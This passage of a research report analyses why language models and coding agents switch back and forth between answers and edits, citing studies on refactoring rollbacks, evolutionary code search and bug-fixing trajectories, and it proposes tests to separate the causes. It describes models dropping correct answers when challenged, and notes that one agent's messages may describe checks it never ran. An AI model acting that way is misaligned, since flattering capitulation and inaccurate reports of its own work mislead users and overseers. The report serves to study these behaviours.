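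The paper describes the movement between right and wrong answers with the same two-state Markov chain used earlier for the library agent, and the chain predicted later accuracy well. But accuracy alone does not determine how often a model alternates. A model that is right 25.8% of the time in the long run could change a right answer to a wrong one 10% of the time and switch between right and wrong, in either direction, at 5% of steps. With the same accuracy, it could change right answers 90% of the time and switch at 46% of steps.

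When Gemini 1.5 Flash was repeatedly asked "Are you sure?", it much more likely followed the first pattern, drifting slowly towards wrong answers and rarely returning to right ones. He et al. predicted that its accuracy would eventually fall from 41.4% to 25.8%, but after nine challenges it had not gone below 36.4%. If the probabilities of switching from right to wrong and from wrong to right stayed constant, their sum was at most about 0.04, so the correlation between successive turns was at least about 0.96.

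GPT-4.1-nano may have alternated more when told "You are wrong". Its accuracy dropped from 31.5% to a low of 19.1%, below the long-run level of 21.8% that the chain predicts. A model that abandons many right answers at one challenge and recovers some at the next could overshoot like this. But the gap is less than three points, so it could also be noise. The chain also treats all wrong answers as one state, so it doesn't capture movement between them.

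### The same record under different requests

Most of these experiments vary the earlier answers shown to the model or the pressure put on it, but B-score also varies the request while keeping the earlier answers visible. Its results are the clearest evidence that seeing earlier answers can lead a model either to repeat its choice or to switch, depending on the request. A model asked for a preference has a reason to repeat itself, but repetition looks like a mistake when the request is for a random choice.

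A log of earlier choices is therefore probably safest for the library agent when the prompt is a question such as "Which library should the project use?" With the same log, the agent could start switching if the prompt contains a request for a new alternative or a challenge to the last decision at every step. To test this directly, researchers could give an agent the same history with each of these prompts, have it choose between two equally good libraries for thirty steps, and record the order of its answers as well as how often it chose each library.

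## Records of coding agents that undo and redo their work

The logs of coding agents record the order of choices, which most tests of bias do not. They show that agents return to code they had abandoned, sometimes more than once, but the reason is harder to establish.

### Ten requests to refactor

*Your Wish Is My Commit* tested coding agents on a task with no natural end, refactoring (improving code's structure without changing what it does). The 60 Java projects they worked on were already tidy. Fifty were standard algorithms of 13 to 229 lines, and ten were highly graded student assignments of about 1,400 to 2,100 lines. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 worked on each project through OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's Claude Code. In each run, a language model playing a developer asked for more refactoring ten times, without saying what to change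 or why. There were 300 runs and 3,000 turns in total.

The researchers listed the named parts of each version, mainly its classes and methods, to track which were added and removed. The rollback count rises by one whenever a turn removes a part that the agent itself had introduced. A second measure counts parts that disappear and later return. If an agent adds a method at turn 2, removes it at turn 4, restores it at turn 6 and removes it at turn 8, the rollback count is two and the second count is one.

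On the algorithm projects, GPT-5.5 removed an average of 1.5 of its own additions per project, compared with 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 7.8 for GPT-5.4-mini and 13.0 for GPT-5.4. Some of the difference is because some models wrote more than others. GPT-5.4 removed about one in four of the parts it added, and Claude Opus 4.8 removed about one in eleven.

Restored parts were much rarer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest average, 1.32 per project, or 66 across all fifty. The two Claude models each averaged 0.02, or one part in fifty projects.

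If the choice is whether to include a method, a rollback is already a reversal, because the agent adds the method and then removes it. Restoring the method is a third switch, which is closer to cycling. The low number of restorations therefore suggests that sustained alternation was uncommon, even under ten identical requests.

Neither measure corresponds exactly to a change of mind. An agent that replaces one of its own methods with a better design adds to the rollback count without returning to an earlier design. The measures also ignore individual lines, so a switch from library A to library B would leave both counts at zero if it changed only import lines and the code inside methods.

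The agents changed nothing in 454 of the 3,000 turns (15%). They explicitly refused in 378 of those turns and asked for a concrete goal in 275, often doing both. But the refusals did not last. Opus first left an algorithm project unchanged at turn 3.2 on average, earlier than any other model. When the requests continued, it went on to change 6.7 times as many lines as the original code contained. GPT-5.4 never left an algorithm project unchanged.

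Standard measures of code quality improved mainly in the first turn and then levelled off, so little in the code justified so much editing. The request to "refactor further" is a more likely cause, because it favours moving away from the current version whatever it looks like, as a request to paraphrase does. When GPT-5.5 refactored a binary search program ten times at each of five effort levels, higher reasoning effort led to more rollbacks and more restored parts.

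### Lines that come back

An evolutionary coding agent keeps a collection of programs written for the same task. At each step, the agent picks one program as the parent, a language model writes a changed version (the child), and an automatic evaluator scores it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* analyses 121 runs of 100 steps each, from four systems and five models. The tasks were six mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles, and ten programming-contest problems in C++.

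The researchers compared each child with its parent, then checked whether each added line matched one that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched. The median gap between deletion and return was five steps. The share of added lines that matched rose during 118 of the 121 runs, typically by 0.3 percentage points per step.

The share could rise even if the agents were not returning to deleted work more often. Deleted lines accumulate during a run, so a line written late has more of them to match than one written near the start. Comparing each new line with the lines deleted by the same step in an unrelated run on the same task would show how many matches to expect by coincidence.

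The 30% also includes more than exact restorations. The main text describes the returning lines as byte-identical, but the appendix explains that the headline rate combines three kinds of match:

- exact copies of deleted lines
- lines that differ from a deleted line only in their numbers
- changes to comments or blank space.

There is no separate figure for comments and blank space. Number-only matches made up 8% of the lines that changed code in the median run, and from 2% to 44% across runs. The form of the edit also made a large difference. On one contest problem, the share for DeepSeek's reasoning model was 20% when it edited the existing program and 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

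Even an exact match can be trivial, because many lines in C++ programs contain only a closing brace, and a new brace matches if an earlier edit deleted one with the same indentation. The count can also miss real returns, such as when a model restores an old method but renames a variable in every line. The 30% figure therefore suggests that a lot of deleted text comes back, but it does not measure how often an agent reverses a decision.

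In one run, the agent twice removed and restored the same line of code. Its task was to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The line set the cooling rate, which controls how quickly the program stops accepting worse arrangements as it searches. The agent changed the rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, then restored the old line four steps later. It removed the line again after another four steps and restored it five steps after that.

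The two values are so close that the programs may have scored about the same. If so, even a slight change bias could have kept the model alternating between them. But a model that guessed at random around a good value would also sometimes return to old numbers.

### A sales policy that swung back and forth

The log in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* suggests a reason for one agent's reversals. GPT-5.5 revised programs that play economic games in a competition, over 725 iterations. In the persuasion game, a seller knows the quality of each product and decides whether to recommend it, and a buyer decides whether to buy. The policy for low-quality products changed three times early on:

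| Iteration | What the seller does with a low-quality product |
|---|---|
| 1 | Skips it |
| 22 | Recommends it |
| 29 | Skips it |
| 31 | Recommends it until the first sale, then changes its behaviour |

According to a development note, if the seller skips a poor product early on, a buyer who would have been profitable may refuse to buy later. But if the seller recommends every product, a buyer who discovers that recommended products were poor has less reason to trust the next recommendation.

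Each policy therefore suits a different stage of the game. If the seller has to follow one policy throughout, there will always be games in which that policy looks wrong, and the coding agent could go back and forth depending on which games it examined last. The condition "until the first sale" let each policy apply where it worked. The agent then stopped switching between them, although the seller's rules continued to change. At iteration 612, for instance, the agent added a rule to sell low-quality products after building up trust.

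This account fits the sequence but does not prove what caused each change. The researchers point out that the agent's messages show how it described a revision, but not whether it ran the checks it mentioned.

Two bargaining rules also went back and forth. One of them moved from a trial mode, in which it had no effect on decisions, to live use and back twice within eight iterations. But only 13 of the project's 725 saved revisions restored an earlier strategy. Tests may have helped keep this number low. Of the 527 revisions that changed strategy code, 493 also changed the tests, which record the decision the program should make in a given situation. A later revision that undoes that decision will fail a test.

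### How often agents undo edits while fixing bugs

In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 models. One of their test sets, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real bug reports, with tests that check whether a fix works. After each edit, the researchers calculated how much of the nearest known correct fix was still missing from the code, and they classed the edit as backtracking if it had increased that amount.

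Among edits that changed the amount, the share that backtracked ranged from 0.9% for GPT-5.2-codex to 16.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. At least one edit backtracked in 2% of GPT-5.2-codex's runs and 36% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Backtracking had little connection with success. Gemini 3.1 Pro backtracked in 14.2% of these edits, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.4% and GPT-5.4 in 1.3%, yet all three fixed about 80% of the bugs. On a test set with larger repairs, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 hardly backtracked.

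These figures do not measure how often agents go from A to B and back to A. They leave out cases where an agent tries a wrong fix and removes it, because the amount missing from the correct fix stays the same, but they include cases where an agent replaces a correct fix with a wrong one, even if it never goes back. In one such run, Gemini 3 Flash's first edit matched a known correct fix exactly. Its second edit replaced that fix with a more complicated condition, and three more edits failed to repair the damage.

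Another run did follow the pattern A, B, A. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed a bug in Astropy, a library for astronomers, then undid the fix to see how the original code behaved. It found a second bug this way, fixed it, and then restored the first fix. The log contains a complete reversal, but the agent had not changed its mind.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, looked for reverts directly. They ran two agent programs, each with four models, on the same 500 bug reports, and studied the resulting 4,000 runs. Their category "EditReversion" covers any case where an agent undoes a successfully applied edit. In their example, an agent changes a file at step 14, tests fail at steps 15 and 16, and the agent restores the original file at step 17.

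They found such reverts more often in runs that failed to fix the bug. Reverting may not have caused the failures, since a hard bug leads to more failed attempts, and undoing a failed attempt is a sensible response to evidence.

### A model that misses its own edits

Some loops may not involve a choice between two versions. In a post titled *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly*, a user of an April 2026 build of the code editor Cursor describes a model that kept undoing and redoing its edits without a clear trigger.

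The reply on Cursor's forum confirms the problem from the logs and says the model keeps trying to make the same edits because it does not detect that they have already gone through. It mentions similar behaviour in other models and suggests stopping the agent, then switching models or starting a new chat.

On this explanation, the model favors the new code every time but misjudges what is in the file. This explains why it repeatedly applies the new code better than it explains why it reverts it. The model might restore the file after a failed second attempt before trying again, but this is a guess.

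Better feedback from the editing tool could prevent this kind of loop. In Gupta and colleagues' system, every successful edit returns a list of the changed lines, so the model does not have to work out whether the edit went through. If adding such a list stopped Composer's loop, that result would support the explanation in the forum reply.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose the log of the library agent shows that it chose A, then B, then A again. Each possible cause predicts a different result when a tester returns to the same point and changes one thing:

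| Possible cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Change bias | The agent tends to leave whichever library is current, even after the tester exchanges them |
| Random variation | The same saved prompt produces A on some repeats and B on others |
| A failed test or other new evidence | The agent stops switching when the tester removes the evidence |
| Contradictory requirements | Each library fails a different requirement, and the swing ends when the agent considers both together |
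| Lost memory | The agent stops returning to A when the prompt includes the missing record |

Random variation can produce this pattern often, even when an agent has no change bias. If an agent picks B with probability *q* at every step, whatever it chose before, any three successive choices form A, B, A or B, A, B with probability *q*(1 − *q*). For an agent that picks B only 10% of the time, this is 9%, so a history of a hundred choices would contain about nine such triples.

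Repeating the saved prompt reveals this variation. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* repeated 36 prompts ten times each, all from moments when a run had found a new best program. For a typical prompt, none of the ten replays reproduced the original program, though the replays recovered a median of 76% of its score. Exact agreement is too strict a test for code, so with the library agent, the tester should check only which library each answer uses.

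Rerunning the whole task is a rougher check. Liu and colleagues took 153 runs with problems such as repeated loops of actions and skipped steps, and repeated each one three times. The problem appeared in at least two of the repeats for only 86 of the runs. Someone who read only a single log would have thought many of these problems were more typical of the agent than they were.

Testing for change bias is harder with code than with a short question. The project's files show which library it uses, so the tester can't just change the word "current" in the prompt and needs two complete versions of the project, A and B, with a patch (a list of line changes) that turns A into B. The agent sees version A with this patch and, separately, version B with the reverse patch. The test results and the rest of the history must be the same in both cases.

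As in any label-swap test, usually accepting both patches indicates a change bias, and usually rejecting both indicates a status quo bias.

If the prompt is "refactor further", the agent may accept both patches because someone asked for a change. The tester should run the same pair with a neutral question, such as "Should the project adopt this patch?" If the agent no longer accepts both, the wording of the original request caused the effect.

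It is easier to check whether new evidence caused a revert. In the example from Liu and colleagues, a tester could return to the point just after the failed tests and delete the test output from the log. If the agent then keeps its edit, the test results caused the revert. The tester should also check that the evidence was new. If A had already failed a test before the agent first left it, the same failure is no reason to leave A a second time.

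When requirements conflict, an agent's switching can look like a series of sensible responses to evidence. Option A might be too slow and option B might break a licensing rule, so each switch fixes one real fault and brings back the other. By the third choice, both faults are in the record, and the tester can ask the agent in one prompt to solve both. If the agent finds a compromise, or reports that none exists and keeps its current choice, it was probably switching because it considered the faults one at a time.

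The seller's policy is the closest example in these records. Some rollbacks in *Your Wish Is My Commit* might have a similar cause. Rollbacks became more pronounced when a simulated expert gave the agents concrete directions, and a later direction may have conflicted with an earlier one.

An agent that has forgotten trying B may try it again for the same reason as before. Forgetting removes the warning that would have stopped it, but does not by itself make B attractive. The tester can restore the warning by adding a note about the earlier attempt to the prompt. A second version of the prompt should instead contain an equally long note about something irrelevant, because a longer prompt can itself change a model's answer.

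Complete loss of memory cannot explain the rollbacks in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, because each request resumed the same session, which preserved the agent's earlier edits and explanations. An agent may still overlook something in its history, however. Missing history is a more plausible cause in evolutionary systems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* recommends trying prompts that show which lines earlier edits deleted, and doing so would also test this explanation.

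Liu and colleagues came close to such a test. They added a monitor that detected repeated loops, discarded the latest step, told the agent that it was repeating itself and asked for "one decisive next step". On the 86 tasks with persistent problems, the share of runs with loops fell from 100% to between 0% and 9%, depending on the model. This suggests that the agents could stop once alerted, but the monitor also removed a step and gave an instruction, so the result does not isolate the effect of memory. The researchers had also picked the tasks because they showed problems, so rerunning them without the monitor would probably have produced fewer loops too.

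### Which records allow these tests

| Record | What it preserves | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| *Your Wish Is My Commit* | Each version of the code and the agents' replies | One run per model and project, plus ten at each effort level on one program |
| *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* | Programs, exact prompts, scores and evaluators | Ten replays of each of 36 prompts |
| *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* | Accepted revisions, tests and game records | No replays of the coding agent's decisions |
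| Gupta and colleagues | Complete conversations, from which they rebuilt the code after each edit | Five runs per task |
| Liu and colleagues | Each action and its result | Three reruns of 153 problematic runs |
| *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly* | Logs held by the company | None reported |

None of these studies swapped the current and proposed versions, so none measured change bias directly. This would be easier to do now with some of the records than with others.

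The seller's history is the least suitable of the research records for an exact replay. Its repository contains the agent's instructions and accepted revisions, but lacks a complete list of rejected proposals and a single fixed identifier for the model that made them. The runs that Gupta and colleagues collected are more useful because a tester could restart a model just before it backtracked, although the reconstruction is only approximate where an agent changed files through an unusual script.

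The evolutionary runs are the best starting point. Their dataset includes the full programs, the exact prompts and the evaluators, so a tester could make two copies of the program from the cooling-rate example, one with a rate of 0.99992 and the other with 0.99988. After checking that the copies' scores were nearly equal, the tester would give each copy to the model a hundred times with an otherwise identical prompt.

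If the model usually changed 0.99992 to 0.99988 and 0.99988 to 0.99992, it would be switching away from whichever value it was given. If it favoured the same value from both starting points, change bias could not explain the alternation. If it usually chose a third value, the return to 0.99992 in the original run was probably a coincidence among many small adjustments.
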